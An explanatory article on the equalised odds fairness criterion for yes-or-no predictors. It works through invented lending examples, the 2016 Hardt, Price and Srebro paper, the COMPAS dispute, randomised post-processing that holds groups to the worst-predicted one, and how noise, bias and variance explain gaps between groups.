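# Equalised odds: what it requires, and why it holds every group to the level of the worst-predicted one

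## What does equalised odds require?

Equalised odds is a test of fairness for systems that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a patient has a disease. A system passes if, in every group compared (racial groups, say, or men and women), it correctly predicts "yes" for the same share of people who have the outcome and wrongly predicts "yes" for the same share of people who do not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the test in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as one of three standard measures of group fairness, alongside demographic parity and equal opportunity.

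### One lending decision

Suppose 800 people from one group, group A, apply to a bank for loans. The bank has a model that predicts whether each applicant will repay, and it lends to everyone who gets a "yes". Half of the 800 would repay and half would default. (A real bank never learns what the people it turned away would have done. The example assumes that somebody knows.) Crossing the predictions with the true outcomes gives four cells:

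| Group A | Prediction: repay (bank lends) | Prediction: default (bank refuses) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 360 true positives | 40 false negatives | 400 |
| Would default | 40 false positives | 360 true negatives | 400 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Here 400 of 800 people would repay, so the base rate is 0.5. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome for whom the model predicts it. The model predicts repayment for 360 of the 400 who would repay, so this rate is 0.9. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome for whom the model predicts it. The model predicts repayment for 40 of the 400 who would default, so this rate is 0.1.

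Both rates divide by a row total, the number of people who share a true outcome. A loan officer might prefer to read down the column and ask what fraction of the 400 borrowers repaid. This fraction is the precision, which equalised odds does not constrain. It is also 0.9 here, but only because the example's numbers are symmetrical. Much of the later dispute over the criterion is about whether fairness should be measured by rows or by columns.

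"Positive" means the outcome the system is designed to detect. In lending examples this is usually repayment, so a false negative is a creditworthy person who is refused a loan. In criminal justice it is usually reoffending, and the false positive is the mistake that hurts the individual. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, that this reversal often confuses people.

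Most models produce a score that ranks people by predicted likelihood of the outcome, and the user picks a threshold above which the prediction is "yes". The FICO credit scores that American lenders use run from 300 to 850, and Hardt and colleagues give 620 as a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. Changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction. A bank that raises it lends to fewer people who would default, but also to fewer who would repay.

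The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade. It plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody qualifies and both rates are 0, to the top right, where it is so low that everybody qualifies and both rates are 1. Approving applicants by coin toss gives a point on the diagonal between these corners, because a coin approves repayers and defaulters equally often. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the further its curve rises above the diagonal.

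Each group has its own curve. A lower curve means that the score is less informative about that group. It does not imply that the group's members default more often, and Hardt and colleagues stress this when they plot the FICO curves of four racial groups.

### The criterion

Write Y for the true outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), Ŷ for the prediction and G for the person's group. A predictor satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ and G are independent conditional on Y. In words: once you know whether somebody would have repaid, learning their group tells you nothing more about which prediction they got. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups a and b, this comes to two equations, one for each value of y:

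Equalised odds requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0.

For y = 1, the equation requires equal true positive rates across groups, and for y = 0 it requires equal false positive rates. Group membership may still be related to who gets a loan, but only through the outcome. If a larger share of one group would repay, a larger share of that group may get loans.

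The bank's model does not satisfy equalised odds. Besides the 800 applicants in group A, the bank has 200 in group B, of whom 100 would repay and 100 would default. The model approves 70 of these repayers and 30 of these defaulters, a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3. Creditworthy applicants in B are three times as likely as those in A to be refused a loan (30 in 100 against 10 in 100). Applicants in B who would default are also three times as likely as those in A to get one.

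Real systems rarely have exactly equal error rates across groups, so researchers usually report the gaps. Here both gaps are 0.2, and meeting equalised odds exactly would require both to be zero.

Equalised odds can apply to any number of outcomes and groups. Many papers call the general condition "separation", and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that the yes-or-no form is a special case of it. The condition also applies directly to a score. If a score is independent of group given the outcome, the groups' ROC curves coincide at every threshold, and any single cut-off produces predictions that satisfy equalised odds.

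### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Demographic parity requires the share of "yes" predictions to be equal across groups, whatever the true outcomes. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in the same paper as equalised odds, requires only true positive rates to match, while equalised odds also requires false positive rates to match. In lending, for example, equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group, but sets no requirement for people who would not repay.

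Two further groups of 100 applicants each illustrate how the tests can give different results. In group C, 50 applicants would repay, and in group D, 20 would. Four lending rules treat them as follows.

| Lending rule | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Total approved | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | C: 50 of 50; D: 20 of 20 | C: 0 of 50; D: 0 of 80 | C: 50; D: 20 | fails | passes | passes |
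| Same quota | C: 40 of 50; D: 20 of 20 | C: 0 of 50; D: 20 of 80 | C: 40; D: 40 | passes | fails | fails |
| Lax with D | C: 40 of 50; D: 16 of 20 | C: 5 of 50; D: 24 of 80 | C: 45; D: 40 | fails | passes | fails |
| Even errors | C: 30 of 50; D: 12 of 20 | C: 5 of 50; D: 8 of 80 | C: 35; D: 20 | fails | passes | passes |

The same-quota rule satisfies demographic parity even though it turns away ten creditworthy people in C and lends to twenty people in D who will default. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on the design of experiments, says equalised odds concerns "parity in error behaviour, not parity in selection rate".

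Satisfying equalised odds is no evidence that a system works. A bank that refuses everybody satisfies it, because both rates are zero in every group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses the example of an invented mortgage lender whose applicants include 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young ones. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones repay on time. In the paper's starting figures, the lender's model approves 30 per cent of the repayers and 30 per cent of the defaulters in both groups. The model satisfies both equalised odds and demographic parity, but the lender could have got the same result by approving applicants at random.

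### Why its authors preferred it in 2016

The simplest remedy for discrimination by a model is to withhold the group label from it. Hardt and colleagues dismissed this "fairness through unawareness" because other features usually reveal the group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of browsing history. Women may be only slightly more likely than men to visit a particular website, but many such visits together identify a person's sex quite well.

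Demographic parity was the better-established alternative, and Hardt and colleagues had two complaints about it, both of which Dwork and others had raised in 2012. It permits a decision maker to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as both groups are selected at the same rate. This can happen without malice, when the developer has little data on one group. If a firm hires diligently from one group and haphazardly from another, the haphazard hires will on average perform worse, and their results will seem to confirm that their group was weaker all along.

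Hardt and colleagues also objected that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. When base rates differ, a model that is right about everybody must approve different shares of the two groups, as perfect foresight does with C and D, and this violates demographic parity. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues could therefore present fairness and accuracy as aligned goals. *FairReweighing* (2025), a paper on fairness in predicting quantities, adopts separation partly for this reason. But the argument is weaker than it sounds, because no lender has perfect foresight, and with imperfect predictors equalised odds can require worse predictions for a group that the model handles well.

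The test also needs only three facts about each person: the prediction, the outcome and the group. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, eight numbers are enough. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because the auditor does not look at the features or the workings of the model. They therefore suit commercial scores like FICO, whose makers keep the formula secret.

An oblivious test, which uses only the joint distribution of outcomes, groups and scores, cannot always distinguish between scores that most people would judge very differently. Hardt and colleagues prove this in the same paper with two imagined cases. In the first, the features are a person's driving record, which is related to group only through the outcome, and something like the language spoken at home, which reveals the group but otherwise has no bearing on the outcome. The most accurate score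 uses both, and so marks people up or down for belonging to a group. In the second, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups, so the most accurate score is wealth itself. The two cases have exactly the same joint distribution, and both scores violate equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as grounds for closer scrutiny, and neither a violation nor a pass as proof of whether a score is fair.

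Unlike demographic parity, equalised odds also requires a trustworthy record of true outcomes. For FICO scores, Hardt and colleagues counted a person as having defaulted if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days during the 18 to 24 months after scoring. Where the only record is of past human decisions, as in much hiring, predictions cannot be checked against true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues say this is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity.

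### The same idea under other names

In the 1960s, psychologists and education researchers began arguing over what makes a test fair. Mary Lewis's 1978 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration covered equal true and false positive rates. Machine learning researchers rediscovered the subject decades later.

Two teams then reached the criterion at almost the same time. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, called their version the absence of "disparate mistreatment". The name builds on two terms from anti-discrimination law: disparate treatment, where a decision changes with a person's group, and disparate impact, where the results fall more heavily on one group. In their example, police decide which of six fictional pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Two of the three men and two of the three women are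 armed. One rule stops two men and two women, so demographic parity holds. Both men it stops are armed, but only one of the two women it stops is. The false positive rate is therefore 0 for men and 1 for women, and the share of armed people who are not stopped is 0 for men and one half for women.

Zafar and colleagues left more room for choice than Hardt and colleagues did. Disparate mistreatment covers several error rates, including the shares of positive and negative predictions that are wrong, and the user chooses which ones matter. For detention before trial, they suggest that equal false positive rates may be enough, since jailing an innocent person is the graver error. For loans, they suggest equal false negative rates, which amounts to equal opportunity.

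### COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica made error rates a public issue by examining COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, and counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants as low risk, against 48 per cent of white ones. With reoffending as the positive outcome, COMPAS failed equalised odds because both its false positive rate and its false negative rate differed between the groups.

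Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated: people with the same score reoffended about equally often whatever their race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the data and agreed. They argued that because 52 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested, higher average scores for black defendants were not a sign of bias. They also objected that ProPublica had reduced a three-level rating to two. When they counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The ratio between the rates grew, however, so the objection does little to defend COMPAS against the charge of unequal false positive rates.

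ProPublica's figures have held up fairly well. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome and so depends little on how many people had each outcome. Neither side had its facts badly wrong, and when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot in general satisfy both sides' fairness criteria. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls that the dispute led to a large academic literature on whether unequal error rates matter at all, while for the public the disparities "seemed to speak for themselves".

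### Equal error rates and equal accuracy

Hardt and colleagues wrote that equalised odds makes accuracy "equally high in all demographics". Taken literally, as the share of decisions that turn out right, this holds only under special conditions. Accuracy mixes the two rates in proportions that the base rate fixes:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate).

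Two groups with the same true and false positive rates have the same accuracy only if their base rates match or the system is equally good at recognising both outcomes. The even-errors rule has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both group C and group D. In C it classifies 30 repayers and 45 defaulters correctly, 75 people out of 100. In D it classifies 12 repayers and 72 defaulters correctly, 84 out of 100. Accuracy is higher in D because the rule is better at spotting defaulters than repayers, and D has more defaulters. Even the lottery of Bargh and colleagues classifies 66 per cent of the young workers correctly but only 57 per cent of the experienced ones.

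Comparing only accuracy can also miss a violation of equalised odds. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 64 per cent of black defendants and 67 per cent of white defendants, so accuracy alone would have shown little wrong.

Groups A and B at the bank both have a base rate of one half, so they differ in accuracy only because their error rates differ. The model classifies 720 of the 800 people in A correctly (90 per cent) and 140 of the 200 in B (70 per cent), which makes 860 correct decisions in 1,000 without a fairness constraint. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and the model cannot achieve A's rates of 0.9 and 0.1 for group B.

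## Why can no group be predicted better than the worst-predicted one?

The bank's model separates repayers from defaulters less well in group B than in group A, perhaps because the bank has seen fewer borrowers like those in B. Unless the bank can improve its predictions for B, it can equalise the two groups' error rates only by making A's worse. Hardt and colleagues proved this in 2016 and showed how to find the best pair of rates that both groups can share. "Better" here means better true and false positive rates, not higher overall accuracy.

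### The rates each group can reach

A yes-or-no model gives each group one point in the ROC plane, written as (false positive rate, true positive rate). The bank's model puts group A at (0.1, 0.9) and group B at (0.3, 0.7). Equalised odds holds when the two points coincide, while equal opportunity holds when they have the same true positive rate.

Suppose the bank cannot retrain the model and can only change its outputs, a step known as post-processing. It knows two things about each applicant, the model's prediction and the group, and it may also toss coins. A complete rule for one group then consists of two numbers. Call p the chance of a loan for somebody whom the model expects to repay, and q the chance of a loan for somebody whom it expects to default. If the model's own rates in the group are f (false positive) and t (true positive), the new rates are:

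new false positive rate = p × f + q × (1 − f)

new true positive rate = p × t + q × (1 − t)

Four rules involve no randomness. Setting p = 1 and q = 0 keeps the model's predictions and gives the point (f, t). Setting p = 0 and q = 1 reverses every prediction and gives (1 − f, 1 − t). Refusing everybody gives (0, 0), and approving everybody gives (1, 1). Because the formulas are linear in p and q, any other choice gives a weighted average of these four points. The reachable points therefore fill a four-cornered region. For group B the corners are (0, 0), (0.3, 0.7), (1, 1) and (0.7, 0.3).

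Subtracting the first formula from the second shows why coin tosses cannot help:

new true positive rate − new false positive rate = (p − q) × (t − f)

Since p − q is never more than 1, changing the outputs can narrow the gap between the two rates but cannot widen it. The gap is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the bank cannot raise B's gap above 0.4 by changing the predictions for B.

### The point that both groups must share

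Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie inside both regions. Here B's region lies entirely inside A's, so the bank can only choose a point that B can reach.

With base rates of one half, the share of correct decisions is one half plus half the gap between the rates. In B's region the gap is at most 0.4, so the share is at most 0.7, and only the point (0.3, 0.7) achieves it. The bank therefore leaves B's predictions alone and moves A to the same place. It can do so by picking a quarter of A's predictions at random and reversing them, which means setting p = 0.75 and q = 0.25:

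| | Model's own predictions | After reversing a quarter of A's |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved in A | 360 of 400 | 280 of 400 |
| Defaulters approved in A | 40 of 400 | 120 of 400 |
| Wrong decisions in A | 80 | 240 |
| Wrong decisions in B | 60 | 60 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 860 | 700 |

The bank reverses 200 predictions, which makes 180 correct ones wrong and 20 wrong ones correct. No applicant in B gets a different decision.

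For messier numbers, a computer can choose p and q for each group, four numbers between 0 and 1, to minimise the expected loss from errors while keeping the two groups' rates equal. The loss and the constraints are linear in the four numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The coefficients come from the counts of predictions, outcomes and groups. Every group must contain some people with each outcome, because otherwise one of the rates would involve dividing by zero. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) makes this assumption explicit. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), later researchers have used this kind of post-processing as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates.

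The table counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a bank usually loses more on a bad loan than it forgoes by refusing a good one. In their study of FICO scores, Hardt and colleagues assume a lender for whom the ratio is 82 to 18, or about 4.6. A bank with these costs would profit from following the model in group A, where it would make 360 good loans and 40 bad ones. In group B it would make 70 good loans and 30 bad ones and lose money, so without a fairness constraint it would lend to nobody in B. Under equalised odds, its best option would be to refuse all 1,000 people, because every other point that B can reach loses money in both groups.

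### When the shared point is worse than both

In the running example one group keeps its accuracy, but this is not guaranteed. Take two more groups, E and F, each with 1,300 applicants, half of whom would repay. The model predicts repayment less often in E, with rates of (0.1, 0.6), than in F, with rates of (0.4, 0.9). Its accuracy is 75 per cent in each group.

| | E, model's predictions | F, model's predictions | Either group at the shared point |
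|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, of 650 | 390 | 585 | 450 |
| Defaulters approved, of 650 | 65 | 260 | 200 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,300 | 975 (75%) | 975 (75%) | 900 (69%) |

The bank cannot give either group the other's true and false positive rates by changing decisions at random. To lower F's false positive rate to 0.1, it would have to cancel a random three-quarters of its approvals in F, and F's true positive rate would fall to 0.225. To raise E's true positive rate to 0.9, it would have to approve a random three-quarters of the people it had refused in E, and E's false positive rate would rise to 0.775.

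The best compromise is where the upper edges of the two regions cross. F's edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.9) and E's from (0.1, 0.6) to (1, 1), and they meet at (4/13, 9/13), or about (0.31, 0.69). The bank reaches this point by approving 3 in 13 of the people it had refused in E and refusing 3 in 13 of those it had approved in F. To the left of the crossing, each extra point on the false positive rate adds 2.25 points to the true positive rate, so moving right is worthwhile. Beyond the crossing it adds only 0.44 points, which is too little to justify going further.

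Tang and Zhang (2022) conclude in *Attainability and Optimality* that a post-processed predictor performs "no better and often worse than the weakest performance" among the groups.

Some of the loss in this example may be avoidable. If the model's predictions come from a score, E and F might have the same ROC curve, with the bank's threshold putting E at (0.1, 0.6) and F at (0.4, 0.9). The bank could then use a stricter threshold for F, bring both groups to (0.1, 0.6) and keep its 75 per cent. It would need the scores to do this, because it can't change the threshold if it has only yes-or-no predictions.

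### Scores and two thresholds

With a score, the bank can place a group anywhere on its ROC curve by choosing one threshold. It can also reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve by applying one threshold to some randomly chosen members of the group and the other to the rest. The bank can therefore reach every point between the diagonal and the curve, with any dents in the curve filled in. This region is the convex hull of the curve, and *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) builds its method on the same geometry.

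Equalised odds again requires a single point inside every group's region. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can reach is the one on the lowest of their curves. The best curve available under equalised odds is therefore the pointwise minimum of the groups' curves. Hardt and colleagues write that the classifier must treat everyone "as poorly as the hardest group".

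Which group is hardest to predict can depend on where along the curves the decision falls. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied the method to credit scores for four racial groups. Hispanic borrowers had the lowest curve at the best shared point, so the method used a single threshold for them and randomised some decisions in the other three groups. In the same paper, with COMPAS defendants divided by both race and sex, African-American men were the group with the single threshold.

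If two groups' curves cross, the bank can avoid randomness by using the threshold in each group that corresponds to the crossing. But the crossing may be a bad operating point, and many pairs of curves meet only at the corners, where the bank approves everybody or nobody. With three or more groups, as Small and colleagues point out, the curves are very unlikely to cross at one common point.

Otherwise, a group with a higher curve needs two thresholds. The bank approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. Suppose the score sorts group A's 800 applicants into four bands, with the bank's original cut-off between the second and the third.

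| Score band in A | Would repay | Would default | Chance of a loan: reversing a quarter | Chance of a loan: two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 160 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Upper middle | 200 | 40 | 75% | 50% |
| Lower middle | 40 | 200 | 25% | 50% |
| Lowest | 0 | 160 | 25% | 0% |

Both lotteries approve 280 repayers and 120 defaulters on average, so both reach (0.3, 0.7). The two-threshold version uses the coin toss only for the 480 people in the middle bands. Several pairs of thresholds usually lead to the same point. In their FICO study, Hardt and colleagues chose the pair with the fewest people between the thresholds.

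Allowing small gaps between groups reduces the loss of accuracy and sometimes removes the need for randomness. Cruz and Hardt (2023) observe in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that the strict criterion can keep every group but one below its best accuracy. In their worked example, allowing gaps of up to 0.05 removed the need for randomness. At the bank, the same tolerance would let group A move to (0.25, 0.75) and raise the number of correct decisions from 700 to 740, though some randomness would remain.

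### Does the limit bind a new model too?

So far the bank has had to use one finished model. Hardt and colleagues show that if it trained a different one, perhaps with fairness built in from the start, it would still face a limit, which depends on the features the bank records.

The best possible score is the true probability that a person repays, given their group and everything else the bank knows about them. Any rule that satisfies equalised odds, however complicated, can be turned into a procedure that uses only this score and the applicant's group. For each applicant, the procedure randomly picks a stand-in from the same group with the same score, and gives the applicant the decision the rule would give the stand-in. People in one group with the same score are equally likely to repay, so the swap does not change how often each decision goes with each outcome, and every group's true and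 false positive rates stay the same. Because the procedure uses only the score and the group, its rates in each group must lie within the region under that group's ROC curve for the score, and so must the original rule's.

No rule that uses the same features can beat the pointwise minimum of those curves. A bank may still gain from retraining if its score is worse than the best one those features allow. To raise the minimum, though, the bank has to record something new that helps to predict repayment in the group that sets it.

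### Adding groups and improving predictions

Each additional group adds another region that must contain the shared point, so it can lower the limit but cannot raise it. Suppose ten people from a new group apply to the bank, and the model's rates for them are (0.4, 0.6). The bank must now bring A and B to (0.4, 0.6) as well, and correct decisions among the original 1,000 applicants fall from 700 to 600. Hardt and colleagues note that the loss a small group causes under equalised odds is not proportional to its size.

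Dividing people into finer groups has the same effect. A rule with equal error rates for every combination of race and sex also has equal error rates for each race and each sex, but the reverse does not always hold. An auditor who asks for the finer comparison therefore leaves the bank with fewer rules to choose from.

Better predictions for the group that sets the limit also allow better decisions for the other group. If the bank improved its model for B from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.8), it could move A there too and make 800 correct decisions instead of 700. Of the extra 100, 20 would be in group B and 80 in group A, where the bank would reverse fewer good predictions. Improving the model for A alone would not help. Even if it became perfect for A, the bank would still make only 700 correct decisions under equalised odds, compared with 940 without the constraint.

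### Why equal opportunity and perfect prediction escape

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so each group's point can stay on the upper edge of its own region. The bank can leave A at (0.1, 0.9) and raise B's true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.9 by approving two-thirds of the people it had refused in B, chosen by lottery. B's false positive rate then rises to about 0.77. A keeps all of its 720 correct decisions and B has about 113, for a total of 833, against 700 under equalised odds. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, no other choice that satisfies equal opportunity does better. With a continuous score the bank does not need a lottery, because it can lower B's threshold until the true positive rates match.

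The bank still bears a cost, though a different one, because its decisions in B become less accurate. It now lends to 77 of the 100 defaulters there instead of 30. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the cost of poor prediction falls on the lender, who can invest in a better model.

A perfect predictor's point is (0, 1), so the four corners of its region are the corners of the whole square. If prediction is perfect in every group, all the groups can share (0, 1) without losing accuracy. If the groups are not predicted perfectly but share the same curve, every point on it is open to all of them, so equalised odds does not push any group below its own curve. It can still keep a group from its best point, because groups with different base rates may do best at different points on the curve and equalised odds permits only one.

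### The objection to deciding by lot

Many people will find the coin toss the hardest part to accept. Under the two-threshold rule, two applicants in group A with the same score and history can get different answers, and chance is the only reason the bank can give the one it refuses.

Small and colleagues give examples from the credit data, where scores run from 0 to 100. Under the two-threshold rule, a white applicant with a score of 49.5 and one with a score of 25 both have a 50 per cent chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2 per cent chance of a loan, which no white applicant has, and no black applicant has a 50 per cent chance.

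Applicants can also exploit the randomness. If the bank tosses a fresh coin for each application, someone in A with a one-in-four chance of approval who applies ten times has a 94 per cent chance of being approved at least once. The group's real error rates would then be far from those the bank had planned. Tang and Zhang warn that misuse may turn a randomised rule into a deterministic one, which generally does not satisfy equalised odds. They prove that a deterministic rule satisfies it exactly only under restrictive conditions on the data.

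There is some evidence that the problem goes beyond the coin. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, found in tests on six prediction tasks that equalised-odds post-processing sometimes increased the share of people whose prediction would change if their group alone changed. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) reports that imposing group fairness can make equally good models' predictions for the same person differ more.

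One way to fix this is to keep the lottery but make the chance of approval rise smoothly with the score. Small and colleagues replaced the flat 50 per cent with continuous curves. The applicant at 49.5 then had between 2.6 and 5.25 times the chance of the applicant at 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy in each racial group changed by less than 0.02 of a percentage point. This is expected from the geometry, because the shared point fixes how many mistakes are made in each group, and the curves only change which applicants they affect. In group A, for example, approving the four bands at rates of 90, 60, 40 and 10 per cent, from highest to lowest, also approves 280 repayers and 120 defaulters. However, the smoother rule leaves all 800 people facing some uncertainty, including the 160 in the top band, all of whom would have repaid.

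A smooth lottery can be fairer to individuals than an ordinary cut-off, which approves one person and refuses another who scored a point lower. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that a suitably spread-out random threshold can satisfy individual fairness, the principle that similar people should have similar chances. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a flat lottery between two thresholds than to randomness in general.

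Another repair is to fix the random draws in advance. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied how closely a fixed rule can imitate a randomised one. One of their methods uses a hash function, a formula that turns each person's record into a number that looks random but is always the same for that record. The bank approves applicants whose chance of a loan is at least as high as their number. Applying again with the same record no longer helps, and the totals stay close to plan. With 240 repayers in A's middle bands, the true positive rate would usually be within 0.04 of the intended 0.7.

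Hashing doesn't help similar applicants get the same answer unless their records are identical. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that in the worst case it gives two similar people different answers about half the time, hardly better than tossing a coin for each. They also examine drawing one random number and using it for everybody. Similar people then nearly always get the same answer, but a group's totals can be far from plan. Everybody in group A's middle bands has the same 50 per cent chance, so one draw approves either all 480 of them or none. A's rates are then (0.6, 1) or (0, 0.4) instead of the planned (0.3, 0.7), and the bank fails equalised odds either way. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues propose a kind of hash function that tends to give similar records the same number. It keeps the totals close to plan and treats similar people almost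 as consistently as a single draw does.

These repairs stop the same person from getting different answers on different days, but they don't give refused applicants a better reason for the refusal. Lohia and colleagues suggest choosing whose prediction to change by a principle, such as how likely the person is to have suffered from bias, though they tested this for equal selection rates and not for equalised odds. The bank could use such a principle to choose which applicants in A get the wrong answer, but the shared point would still require 160 more wrong answers than the model would have given.

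## Why is one group predicted worse, and what does scarce data do?

To raise the shared point above (0.3, 0.7), the bank has to predict better in group B, and how it can do that depends on why its predictions there are poor. The features it records may not predict repayment well in B, the model may have the wrong form for that group, or it may have been trained on too few people from it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into parts that match these causes. They advise looking for the cause before constraining the model, because each has its own remedy. More data of the same kind helps only when the model was trained on too few examples.

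### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the bank could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train the same kind of model on each. For applicants with identical recorded features, some of the models would predict repayment and others default. Chen and colleagues call the prediction that most of the models make the main prediction. The optimal prediction is the best guess that the features allow.

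Noise is the chance that the optimal prediction is wrong. Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 otherwise. Variance is the share of the models whose prediction differs from the main one.

Suppose 80 per cent of applicants of this type repay. The optimal prediction is repayment, and the noise is 0.2. If 90 per cent of the models predict repayment, the bias is 0, the variance is 0.1, and the expected error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. With unlimited data, all the models would predict repayment, and the error would fall only to the noise level of 0.2.

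Now suppose the model has the wrong form, so that 90 per cent of the trained models predict default. The bias is 1 and the expected error is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With more data, all the models would predict default and the error would rise to 0.8.

Averaging over everybody in a group gives the group's error:

group's error = noise + bias + variance

When predictions are yes or no, the terms in the sum need weights. Variance is subtracted wherever the main prediction is wrong, as in the second case, and the weight on noise depends on how often the models agree with the optimal prediction. In the first case the weighted noise is 0.16, which added to a variance of 0.1 gives 0.26. Chen and colleagues prove that the same split works for false positive and false negative rates separately, so it applies to both halves of equalised odds. The gap between two groups is then the sum of the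 differences in noise, bias and variance. These differences can have opposite signs, so the gap can be small even when the groups differ in all three.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the errors in B come from noise, the bank has to record something new about its applicants. If they come from bias, it needs a more flexible model. For example, a model that assumes the chance of repayment rises steadily with income will fit B badly if the chance rises and then levels off among the incomes common in B, though it can still fit A well if the rise is steady across A's incomes. If the errors come from variance, the bank needs data on more past borrowers from B.

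Here is how this might go for the bank, with invented figures and equal error rates for repayers and defaulters:

| What the bank does for group B | B's error | Shared point | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | (0.3, 0.7) | 700 |
| Collects unlimited records of the same kind | 20% | (0.2, 0.8) | 800 |
| Also uses a more flexible model | 16% | (0.16, 0.84) | 840 |
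| Also records new features | 12% | (0.12, 0.88) | 880 |

If B's 30 per cent were all noise, the second and third rows would still show 700. More data raises the limit only to the extent that variance was lowering it.

Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can close the expected gap without new information only if it predicts worse than the features allow. Post-processing closes the gap this way. They suggest treating its random changes to predictions as variance added to the better-predicted group, and reversing a quarter of A's predictions adds exactly this kind of variance. They think giving up accuracy makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

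Telling the causes apart is harder than defining them. The bank can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of its data, but noise and bias are difficult to separate when there are many features. Chen and colleagues therefore rely on learning curves, which track a group's error as the number of training examples, n, grows. They fit the formula

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, a mixture of noise and lasting bias. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, for example, the error is 0.3 at 100 examples, 0.2 at 400 and 0.12 at 10,000. The estimate of δ is shaky, because at realistic sample sizes the other term usually dominates.

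### Income, mortality and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. The first holds census records of 32,561 adults, two-thirds of them men, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women do. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on 80 per cent of the records, without using sex as an input. The false negative rate, which is 1 minus the true positive rate, was 0.388 for men and 0.448 for women. The false positive rate was 0.111 for men and 0.033 for women.

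As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates shrank by 40 per cent. Extrapolated to unlimited data, the fitted curves give a gap of about 0.04, compared with 0.06 in the rates above. For false positive rates they give a gap of about 0.08, the same as before. So more census records would slightly narrow the gap in false negative rates but not the gap in false positive rates, and the model would still fail equalised odds.

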